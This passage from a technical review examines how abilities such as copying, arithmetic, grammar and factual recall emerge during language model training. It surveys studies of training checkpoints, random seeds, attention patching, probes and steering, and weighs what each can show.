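| OLMo 1B | 7% at 117 billion tokens | 70% at 264 billion | 0.43 |
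| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4% at 20 billion tokens | 42% at 104 billion | 0.46 |

The average rates per token are almost the same. OLMo's rise looks steeper on a logarithmic axis because it began later, when doubling the amount of training took many more tokens. The rise could still have been much faster than the table implies, since all of it might have happened within a small part of the 147-billion-token gap between checkpoints. Each model also had only one training run.

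Attention heads don't all reorganise at once. In both OLMo and OLMoE, the induction heads that perform copying formed well before most of the sinks. OLMo had at least three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but sinks did not make up half of all its heads until 264 billion. The corresponding figures for OLMoE were 20 billion and 419 billion tokens.

*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined 45 checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2 and found another late change. The number of retrieval heads, which fetch relevant information from earlier in the context, stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then rose sharply, by about 3.5 times. The paper notes that this was observed in a single run and may depend on that run's data and training schedule.

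Counting heads can create artificial jumps, much as exact match can, because a head counts only once it passes a cut-off. The underlying attention scores are more informative. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head's attention to the correct token was 0.2 times the baseline at 0.5 billion training tokens, 3.9 times at 1.1 billion and 172 times at 6.3 billion. The pattern had therefore started to form before the head passed Xu's cut-off of 50 times the baseline, but Xu sampled no checkpoints between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the data don't show how quickly it grew in that interval.

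### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Arithmetic was one of the first abilities that Wei and colleagues called emergent, and its circuit looks quite different from an induction head. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied short problems such as "226 − 68 =" in four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the later layers produce the answer. A circuit of these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on problems it could solve.

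Within the MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough to produce most of this performance. Each one implements a simple rule, or heuristic. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls within some interval. Each rule raises logits only slightly, but several rules usually raise the logit of the correct answer.

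The researchers tracked these rules in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already present rose gradually. At each checkpoint, the neurons that remained until the end of training provided on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every checkpoint, so the model does not seem to have used a different method earlier in this period.

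A collection like this has no final component that switches the ability on. Suppose a wrong answer leads the right one by 2 logits, and each relevant rule adds 0.1 to the right answer's logit. The first 20 rules make the right answer more probable without putting it ahead, and the 21st puts it ahead. The rules may be new and their combined effect may grow gradually, yet accuracy may still jump, so this case could combine all three hypotheses.

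The strength of the rules seems to matter as well as their number. In Llama 3, problems the model got wrong had, on average, more relevant heuristic neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. An ability could therefore improve as existing rules become stronger, without any new ones.

Nikankin and colleagues did not test this at the onset. They began at step 23,000, after about 48 billion tokens of training, because it was the earliest checkpoint they examined with good arithmetic performance. The Pythia developers published checkpoints every 1,000 steps before that point, so researchers could measure whether the heuristics' support for correct answers was growing while accuracy was still near zero.

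## Random seeds, and attention patterns copied between checkpoints

Most studies that follow circuits across checkpoints use one training run per model size. But two runs of the same model can turn out differently, because a number called the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training text. If a single 410-million-parameter model has an ability and a single 160-million-parameter model lacks it, the cause could be the size or the seed. Using the same seed for both doesn't rule out the seed as the cause. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that one seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

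The seed affects some measurements much more than others. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies of each of five Pythia models, which gave ten runs per size. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. Only two of the fifty runs stood out, and both had spikes in their training loss. But the runs agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally popular options, two such runs would give the same answer to about five questions in eight.

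*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token predictions of models trained from five of these seeds. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, when the models started to use context instead of relying on word frequencies, their predictions became less similar, even though every model's loss was falling. The larger models' predictions later slowly became more similar again, but the smallest models' never did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between bigger models, with 1.3 billion parameters, even when only their initial weights differed.

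### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks, using hundreds of random seeds. In the counting task, the model receives two numbers and writes out the sequence from one to the other. Models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Each model size had 250 runs for counting and 200 for addition.

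At the smallest sizes, every run failed the longer addition problems. At many of the larger sizes, the runs split into a low-accuracy group and a high-accuracy group, so a plot of accuracy against size could look very different depending on the seed. On the counting task, with the same data and training settings, one seed produced a sudden jump and another a fairly steady rise.

Exact match can artificially split runs into two groups, so the researchers also used a continuous metric, the highest token loss in each answer, averaged over answers. They did not average over all tokens because errors are rare, and a few wrong digits would hardly change that average. The two groups remained, although the failed runs were more spread out on the counting task.

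Addition runs first succeeded at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth, and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They call this the minimum capacity for the task. Success became common only at larger sizes. A plot with one run per size is therefore likely to show where success becomes common, which can be well above the size where it becomes possible. On counting, one-layer models of every width handled the sequence lengths they had trained on almost perfectly, but none could count further.

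The following example shows how a smooth trend can look like a jump. Suppose a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises evenly through the middle sizes:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 48% | 5% and 90% equally |
| 4 | 75% | 69% | 90% |
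| 5 | 95% | 86% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 68% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%. The jump could occur between any two neighbouring sizes. In most of the other cases, the score rises and then falls at a larger size.

On addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except between two and three layers, where success first became possible. On counting, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider. Successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came from a lower chance of success.

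A circuit that exists from the start could produce two groups of runs, one that seems to have the mechanism and one that seems to lack it, even though this split seems to favour new assembly. In the model by Nam and colleagues, a skill takes 4.4 units of time to grow from 10% to 90% of its full strength. If random differences spread the midpoint of this growth evenly over 40 units, only about 11% of runs would be between those levels at any moment in the middle of that period, and the rest would look like clear successes or failures.

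This explanation fits the addition and counting results less well, because Zhao and colleagues trained every model until it converged on the training lengths. The failed runs had probably learned a method that works only for short problems.

A third experiment shows more directly that runs can learn different mechanisms. Models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can the dog that can't swim run?" The correct rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which here gives "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules. Most of the 80 six-layer runs followed the correct rule almost perfectly on new sentences that distinguished the two, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule rather than a weak version of the correct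 one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently.

### Eighty versions of a Qwen model

Repeating a large model's full pretraining this many times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues randomised part of a finished model. They used the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. For the smaller model, they did this 80 times for each mixture.

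When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. At 10%, some still did, while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or higher. The larger model already did so consistently with 10% MMLU data.

The loss on the MMLU answers also showed separate groups at the 10% mixture, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). At 5%, the loss separated the weak models into groups that accuracy did not distinguish. The distribution of the general training loss had only one peak, so the split was specific to the exam task.

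A score near zero is worse than guessing, which means the model usually failed to give a valid option. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they had learned the answer format. Most of the weights also came from a model that had already learned MMLU. The experiment shows that a small random change can determine whether a model relearns how to use its existing abilities, but it is weaker evidence about how a model acquires them during pretraining.

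### The point of emergence in Pythia

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared models at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked at when an ability appears during training. They used the ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Their main task was copying. Each prompt contained a string of numbers, followed by the same string without its last number, which the model had to supply. The researchers counted the ability as present if the correct token was the model's most probable next token. They defined the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint where this was true and the checkpoint before it.

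Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average.

The definition uses a cut-off, so the researchers also tracked the probability of the correct token. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), Baherwani's blog post about the work, describes a 410-million-parameter run where this probability stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval. The metric is continuous, so the scoring did not create this jump.

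The researchers found similar jumps on three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and indirect object identification. At about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), models trained from most seeds did not learn indirect object identification. Dahiya and Blondin reported nearly 100% accuracy for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, but they used a looser test. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the repeated one, whereas in this study it had to be more probable than every other token.

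### Patterns from the later checkpoint

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues took the checkpoints on either side of the point of emergence and copied attention patterns from the later one into the earlier one. An attention head computes a value vector for every token, and its output at position i is a weighted sum of these vectors:

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight that the head gives to token j, and vⱼ is that token's value vector. The researchers ran the same prompt through both checkpoints and replaced A in the earlier one with A′ from the later one. They left the value vectors and all the other weights unchanged. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, so the relevant token has a weight of 0.01. If the replacement raises this to 0.6, the token contributes 60 times as much to the head's output, but its value vector still comes from the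 earlier checkpoint.

They first patched each head separately, ranked the heads by how much patching raised the probability of the correct answer, and then patched the top 16 together. There is no theoretical reason to choose exactly 16. The probability rose further as they patched more heads, so no single head was responsible for the jump. Sixteen is about 4% of the 384 heads in the 410-million-parameter model, but it would be a third of the 48 heads in the 70-million-parameter model, which would make the test much less selective.

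Patching the selected heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. On the copying task, according to the blog post, patching two heads was enough to recover most of it. Their attention patterns had been roughly uniform before the onset. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied.

In indirect object identification, by contrast, one of the selected heads already gave substantial weight to the wrong name, John, before the onset. At the later checkpoint, most of its weight had moved to Mary. Training seems to have only had to redirect this head's attention, which is a smaller change than forming a new connection.

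The selection also left out some heads that affected the answer. Many of the highest-ranked heads, especially at early checkpoints, were turning into attention sinks. The researchers excluded any head whose attention to the first token had increased at every position, because they wanted interpretable patterns. But a head that becomes a sink may stop adding misleading information. The excluded heads could therefore be part of the explanation, especially since Dahiya and Blondin found that some Pythia heads interfere with the right answer early in training.

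### Supplying the pattern during training

The patching experiment shows what the earlier checkpoint can do with a better attention pattern. To test whether learning the pattern delays an ability, researchers have to intervene during training. Gopalani and Hu (2025) did this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with a small transformer that added neighbouring numbers in a list. Its loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly.

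The researchers knew which input numbers each answer depended on, so they could calculate the share of attention that went to those numbers. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over training, more gradually than the loss fell. Much of the rise came while the loss was barely changing. When the researchers multiplied the attention to the relevant positions by 10, the model learned faster. When they multiplied it by 0.5 or 0.2, it learned much more slowly.

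They then fixed some weights from a fully trained model and retrained the rest from random values. The plateau disappeared when they kept the trained attention pattern, but remained when they kept the trained MLP or the trained embeddings, which represent the tokens as vectors. Attention was therefore the slow part to learn in this network.

Baherwani and colleagues adapted the method to a task called a linear map. The model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit is 1 if an odd number of the input bits in a particular set are 1. In the standard version, every output bit has its own set of three input bits, fixed throughout training. A matrix A has a 1 wherever an output bit depends on an input bit, so it also describes the ideal attention pattern.

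A one-layer transformer learned the output bits one at a time, with a plateau before each drop in loss. At the moment of one such drop, the attention of two heads narrowed to the right input bits. With different seeds, the model learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then trained the model with c × A added to its attention scores before the softmax, where c is a constant. This multiplies the unnormalised weight of every relevant token by e^c. With this change, the loss fell smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version with eight input bits per output, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the added pattern finished learning in under 1,000.

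The difficulty follows the number of patterns the model might have to search through. The task was hardest when each output depended on about half of the 16 bits, and easy when each depended on all of them. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16, 560 ways to choose three, and only one way to choose all 16. If the difficulty came mainly from the arithmetic, the task should get harder with every bit the model has to add up.

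In a second task, models had to apply an update rule to rows of coloured cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Longer rows, and therefore longer contexts, led to longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers added the right attention pattern, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

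More attention heads also helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for the pattern independently, which could explain why larger models succeed more often. Suppose each head has a 1% chance of finding the pattern during training and one head is enough. Training would then succeed 38% of the time with the 48 heads of the 70-million-parameter Pythia, 76% with the 144 heads of the 160-million-parameter model, and 98% with the 384 heads of the 410-million-parameter model. The chance of success would rise smoothly with size even though each run either finds the pattern or does not. These figures are only illustrative, because real heads influence one another and copying seems to need at least two.

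### What was missing before the onset

When patching raises the probability of the right answer, the earlier checkpoint must already have been able to use the copied attention pattern. Its value vectors contained the information the answer required, and its later layers could turn that information into a prediction, but it lacked a way to direct attention to the right tokens. New assembly predicts this result.

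The theory of Zucchet and colleagues explains why the parts might become ready in this order. In their simplified model, attention receives no useful training signal until the weights that process the relevant token have begun to improve, so those weights start learning first. After that, the two speed up each other's learning.

However, the "one missing part" may be a whole chain of components, because the later checkpoint used all its preceding layers to compute the copied pattern. For instance, if researchers supply an induction head's finished pattern, the earlier checkpoint no longer needs the previous-token head. The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint lacks something needed to compute the attention pattern, but not how many components are involved.

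On copying tasks, the patched attention pattern supplies much of the solution, because once a head attends to the right number, the model only has to repeat it. The result would be more surprising on a task where the model still had to do something difficult with that information.

One way to test this would be to take the attention pattern from a prompt where the answer is in a different position. If the old model then outputs whatever token its own prompt has at that position, the patch is supplying the position and the old model is copying the token there. Other controls would test whether the choice of heads matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which patches head outputs between prompts, requires a larger effect than patching the same number of randomly chosen heads produces. This comparison is especially relevant here because Baherwani and colleagues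 chose the heads that most increased the correct answer's probability on the same prompt.

Patching in one direction also can't show that these heads are the only route to the ability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that inserting values from a working run into a failing one tests whether those values are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while the reverse tests whether they are necessary. Here, the reverse test would put the earlier checkpoint's attention patterns into the later one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that several pathways may each be sufficient. The claim that attention is the bottleneck in Pythia would be stronger if the researchers had also transferred MLPs and found little effect, as Gopalani and Hu did in their small model.

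Gradual strengthening is also possible. A head that looks roughly uniform might already give the right token slightly more weight than the others, and the patch would then replace a weak preference with a strong one. To test this, researchers could insert mixtures of the old and new patterns and measure how the logit of the correct answer responds. They could also examine the raw attention scores at earlier checkpoints. If the score for the right token had been rising steadily for a long time, the softmax could have turned that rise into a rapid change in attention.

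The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is too far to show how quickly the patterns formed. That gap is only 0.7% of the whole run, so for an ability that appears late, the change is fast compared with the training before it. But between steps 1,000 and 2,000 the total amount of training doubles, so a pattern could form gradually and still seem to appear all at once.

Each onset was also measured on a single prompt. The researchers chose this method partly because the ability emerges at different points for different prompts, even within the same task. An average over many prompts could therefore rise more gradually than the curve for any one of them. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a copying algorithm at one time and learn when to apply it at other times.

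To see whether different prompts use the same mechanism, they compared the 16 selected heads for pairs of copying prompts in seven of the 410-million-parameter runs. On average, the two sets shared six heads, nearly five times the overlap expected from random selection. In one run, they shared only two, barely above chance. Copying in these models thus seems to use some of the same heads across prompts, but a list of heads from one prompt is a poor description of the whole circuit.

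All the Pythia models in the study have fewer than half a billion parameters, and the tasks are elementary. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The linear map also differs from ordinary language because the relevant positions are the same in every example. In text, the positions a head needs to attend to depend on the words.

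### Onsets with more regular timing

Some abilities appear at more predictable times. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three seeds for each. Induction heads formed at nearly the same time across seeds. A formula based only on batch size and context length predicted the timing closely, and adding model size did not significantly improve the prediction.

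Induction heads also form early in Pythia, so the later and more variable onset of number copying must depend on something else, such as sharper attention or learning to apply existing heads to this kind of prompt. Repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, so they may give induction heads a stronger and steadier training signal than repeated strings of numbers give number copying.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, compared 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Runs whose previous-token head formed earlier also gained the ability earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared. Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only about 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

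But the previous-token head was not enough for the ability to appear. Howe also designed an artificial language where attention to the previous token is useful for another reason, and trained ten models on it under conditions that prevented them from learning induction. All ten formed the head without developing the ability.

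## Probes: whether the information is present before the ability

In Howe's experiment, a model could form a previous-token head without gaining the ability that normally depends on it. A model's activations can likewise contain information before its answers reflect it. Researchers usually look for this information with probes, which they can train at any checkpoint without knowing the circuit.

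Take subject–verb agreement. The researchers run a checkpoint on several hundred prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", record the activation vector h at the last token, and label each prompt as singular or plural. They leave the model's weights unchanged and fit only a vector w and a constant b, so that

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

matches the labels as closely as possible. They then test the probe on prompts with different nouns. They usually train a new probe for each checkpoint, because the directions that encode a property can change during training.

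A probe's result depends on which token it reads. A probe at "keys" can learn the grammatical number from the word itself, but a probe at "cabinet" can succeed only if some component has moved the information there. If the information is present at "keys" but absent at "cabinet" before the ability appears, the connection between them is probably missing, as new assembly predicts. A faint early signal at "cabinet" fits gradual strengthening better, and a signal there that rises steadily while the ability appears suddenly fits thresholded readout. Even if a probe at "cabinet" clearly succeeds before the ability appears, new assembly is still possible, because the missing part could lie between that activation and the output.

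### Probes that learn the task themselves

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn to compute the answer from simpler information in the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check. In a control task for parts of speech, every distinct word receives a random tag, which the probe can only memorise. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on real tags and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than MLP probes on this task, at similar accuracy.

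Selectivity, the gap between a method's scores on real and random tags, can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations normally identify the word, which determines its random tag, so they can help predict random tags even though the control assumes they can't.

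Another check is to probe the model before training. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight language models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, probes of the trained models scored only 0.04 to 0.05 higher than probes of randomly initialised ones, which scored 0.68 to 0.69. For the other, the gap was 0.17 to 0.22. Only the second result is good evidence that training made much of the information easier to read.

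A failed linear probe before the onset is also hard to interpret, and is only weak evidence that the information was missing. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can read it. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector h each hold one bit. The activations determine whether the bits differ, but no linear probe can detect this. An MLP probe can, but it may be doing the comparison itself.

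### Information the model does not use

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can change that information and see whether the answer changes. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia models six pairs of items, some distracting text and a question about one pair. When the model answered incorrectly, they pushed its activations away from its answer and towards another one, along a direction taken from a probe's weights. These are the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model:

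| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired by a push towards the correct answer | Repaired by a push towards the probe's answer | Repaired by a random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 8,000, the later layers could already turn a strong signal into the right answer. The two targeted pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the difference of 183 repairs means the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298 prompts. By the end of training, pushing toward the probe's answer repaired 64% of the errors. However, the researchers changed different layers at different checkpoints, and the push was half the length of the activation vector. A successful repair shows that the model can respond to this direction, but not that it normally uses it.

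Ravulapalli and Chadha also explain why a probe can seem to find information missing from the model's output when the output in fact contains it. Suppose the logit for option A is always 0, and the logit for option B is −1 when B is correct and −2 when A is correct. The model always answers A, but the logit for B reveals the right answer every time. Comparing a probe with the model's top choice would miss this. They compared decoders trained on the final activations with decoders trained on the logits and found no clear advantage for the activations on errors at the end of training.

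### Robot programs

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) describes a case where the information and the ability appeared together. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language for controlling a robot on a grid. The programs used five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker. Each training example showed five pairs of grids, before and after the program ran, followed by the program, but it didn't include the grids in between.

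The researchers then asked the model to write programs for new pairs of grids. After each command it wrote, they probed its activations for the robot's position relative to its start, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. Their score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

The share of correct programs stayed near 10% for the first half of training, reached 25% after three quarters, and ended at 92%. The linear probe's score fell to its lowest point in the third quarter, then rose steadily as the programs improved. Over the second half of training, the two measures had an R² of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. This is limited evidence of a connection, because it comes from about ten snapshots and any two steadily rising quantities correlate strongly.

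The high probe scores earlier in training were misleading. At one point, the model answered every prompt with the same program, which picked up a marker nine times. The robot never moved, so its state was easy to predict.

To find out how much the probe was working out for itself, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they reassigned all five commands, so that "turn right", for example, meant "move". They ran the model's programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting states from the original activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones. These are the scores for the current state at the end of training:

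| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The lower scores under the new meanings suggest that the model represented the robot's actual state. The gap probably understates how much it did, because a probe could translate the original states into the new ones, especially when the only change was to swap left and right. But the two-layer MLP scored over 76% under meanings the model had never learned, so its score under the original meanings is a poor measure of what the model itself computes.

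This intervention changed the probe's labels without changing the model, so it does not show that the model used the robot's state to choose commands. The simultaneous rise is compatible with either a new circuit that tracks the state or an older one that became stronger.

### Grammar in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested the causal role of an internal structure by changing how they trained BERT, a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. To measure this, the researchers found the best head for each relation and checked how often its strongest attention identified the right word. This probe has no weights to train, so it can learn little grammar itself.

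The attention structure formed abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in loss that lasted from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at BLiMP, which tests whether it scores a grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", higher than an ungrammatical one, such as "These patients do respect himself". Both changes remained sharp under continuous metrics, so thresholds in the scoring do not explain them well.

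Chen and colleagues then added a term to the training loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here L_MLM is the ordinary loss and γ measures the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises this attention, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
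| Normal training | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

With the penalty in place throughout, the model showed no clear onset in attention structure or grammatical ability. This evidence seems too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the penalised models kept about 70% of the normal gain over chance. The researchers also say that the model eventually found other ways to represent some of these abilities. The penalty raised the loss on ordinary text too, so some of the drop in BLiMP accuracy may reflect a weaker model overall.

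Across 25 BERT models with different seeds, better attention structure was not associated with better grammar. This might be because the structure only needs to reach a certain level to help. When the researchers rewarded this structure, BLiMP scores began rising sharply before it had finished developing. A comparison of finished models that had all passed that level would then show no relationship, even if the structure had helped each of them learn.

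### Facts about places and people

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed factual recall in OLMo-7B, an open model, across 40 checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. It compared 113 facts, mostly about places, such as the capital of Canada, with 47 facts whose answers were people's names, such as the director of *The Godfather*. The model first answered 80% of the location facts correctly after about 104 billion tokens, and 80% of the name facts after about 293 billion.

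Hakimi and colleagues call their method probing, but they prompted the model and checked the first token of its answer rather than training a classifier on its activations. The result therefore shows when the model could state the facts, not when the information first appeared inside it. There was some earlier progress, since by about 272 billion tokens the correct name was usually among the model's ten most probable answers, though often not first. The researchers suggest that names take longer because the training data contain more prominent people than prominent places, which leaves more candidates.

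An ordinary probe would struggle with facts such as countries' capitals, because a classifier trained on some countries would not have the other countries' capitals among its labels. Hakimi and colleagues instead traced which components contributed to the model's predictions. The number of contributing attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024 over training, and heads specific to individual answers often changed roles. New circuits may have formed, but the count depends on the cut-off for how much a head must contribute to be included.

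*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives more direct evidence of early internal progress. It trained models to recall attributes of individuals, and their recall plateaued before it improved. During the plateau, the models developed attention circuits that could extract the facts. The researchers tested this by restarting training with attention patterns from checkpoints of an earlier run. Part of the mechanism seems to have formed before the models could use it to recall facts.

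### Readable activations and late answers

Sometimes the delay comes from the last step of the computation. The readout, or unembedding, is a matrix with one row for each token. A token's logit is the dot product h·w of the final activation vector h and the token's row w. "Are" gets a higher logit than "is" only if h·(w_are − w_is) is positive. A probe can find a direction in h that separates singular from plural even if w_are − w_is does not point that way.

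*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by step 512 of training, a probe could read the subject's number almost perfectly from the activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, but the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. Probes trained on the prompt's tokens alone, or on random numbers, stayed near chance. Even the best readout from other intermediate checkpoints performed at chance on the step-512 activations, so the activations themselves had to change before any of those readouts could express the answer.

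To test whether the readout could also delay an answer, they trained models with 31 million parameters and varied only the readout's learning rate. At a quarter of the normal learning rate, the model's predictions caught up with the probe by step 2,048 instead of step 1,024. Each setting had only one run, and the probe predicted how common the next word was, a simpler property than grammatical number. In Pythia, the readout reorganises mostly between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, so this delay matters mainly for abilities that appear very early.

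*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an ability that emerged later in training. The researchers added an artificial signal to a model's activations and asked the model to report where it was. After 8.4 billion tokens, a probe on the 32-billion-parameter model located the signal 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time. The researchers had inserted the signal themselves, and a probe could already locate it 37.2% of the time in the untrained model, so the model mostly had to learn how to report it.

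Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers on eight tasks, including copying, addition and multiplication. Probes on the last layer could identify the correct next token before the models could do the task. However, Billa counted a task as learned only when accuracy stayed at or above 50% for three checkpoints in a row. The probability of the correct answer passed its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier, so some of the probes' lead may come from that cut-off.

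### Hidden abilities in image models

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) elicited an ability by steering the model internally before ordinary prompts could elicit it. They studied image-generating diffusion models, so the result may not apply to language models. The models were trained on images of large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested on whether they could draw a small blue circle.

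With normal prompts, some runs drew small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, and others never learned to. When the researchers strengthened the component of the model's internal conditioning vector that represented "blue", all five runs could draw them from about step 6,000. Exaggerating the colour in the prompt worked from about the same step.

Before then, neither method worked. The hidden ability therefore also appeared suddenly, which makes it less likely that it built up gradually and only showed once it passed a threshold. To find out what changed afterwards, the researchers put the prompt-processing module from a fully trained model into earlier checkpoints. Normal prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as steering. The part of the model that generates images seems to have been ready by step 6,000, while the part that interprets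 prompts needed more training.

In a test with photographs of faces, the models did not learn to generate images of women with hats from ordinary prompts within 2 million training steps, but they could generate them when steered.

### What the order of events implies

When information is clearly present before an ability appears, the model cannot be first acquiring that information at the onset, though it may be connecting it to the output then. Steering that brings out the ability early shows that the later parts of the model already work, as did the copied attention patterns in Pythia. If steering has no effect, either those parts are not ready or the researchers steered in the wrong direction.

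The comparison also has to use similar metrics. If researchers score the probe token by token and the model by exact match, the information can seem to be present before the ability even when the model used it as soon as it appeared.

When information and ability rise together, it is unlikely that a probe could have read the information long before the model could use it. Both could still have a common cause, such as better attention to the input, without either one producing the other. Jin and Rinard saved a snapshot every 4,000 steps, so their results could not show whether the information appeared before the ability if the gap was much shorter than that.

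## Sparse features tracked across checkpoints

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders can find properties that researchers didn't choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most.

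A crosscoder describes all the checkpoints with a single list of features, so researchers can follow each feature through training. If they instead train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint, they get separate lists, and feature 12 in one has no particular relation to feature 12 in the next.

### How a crosscoder works

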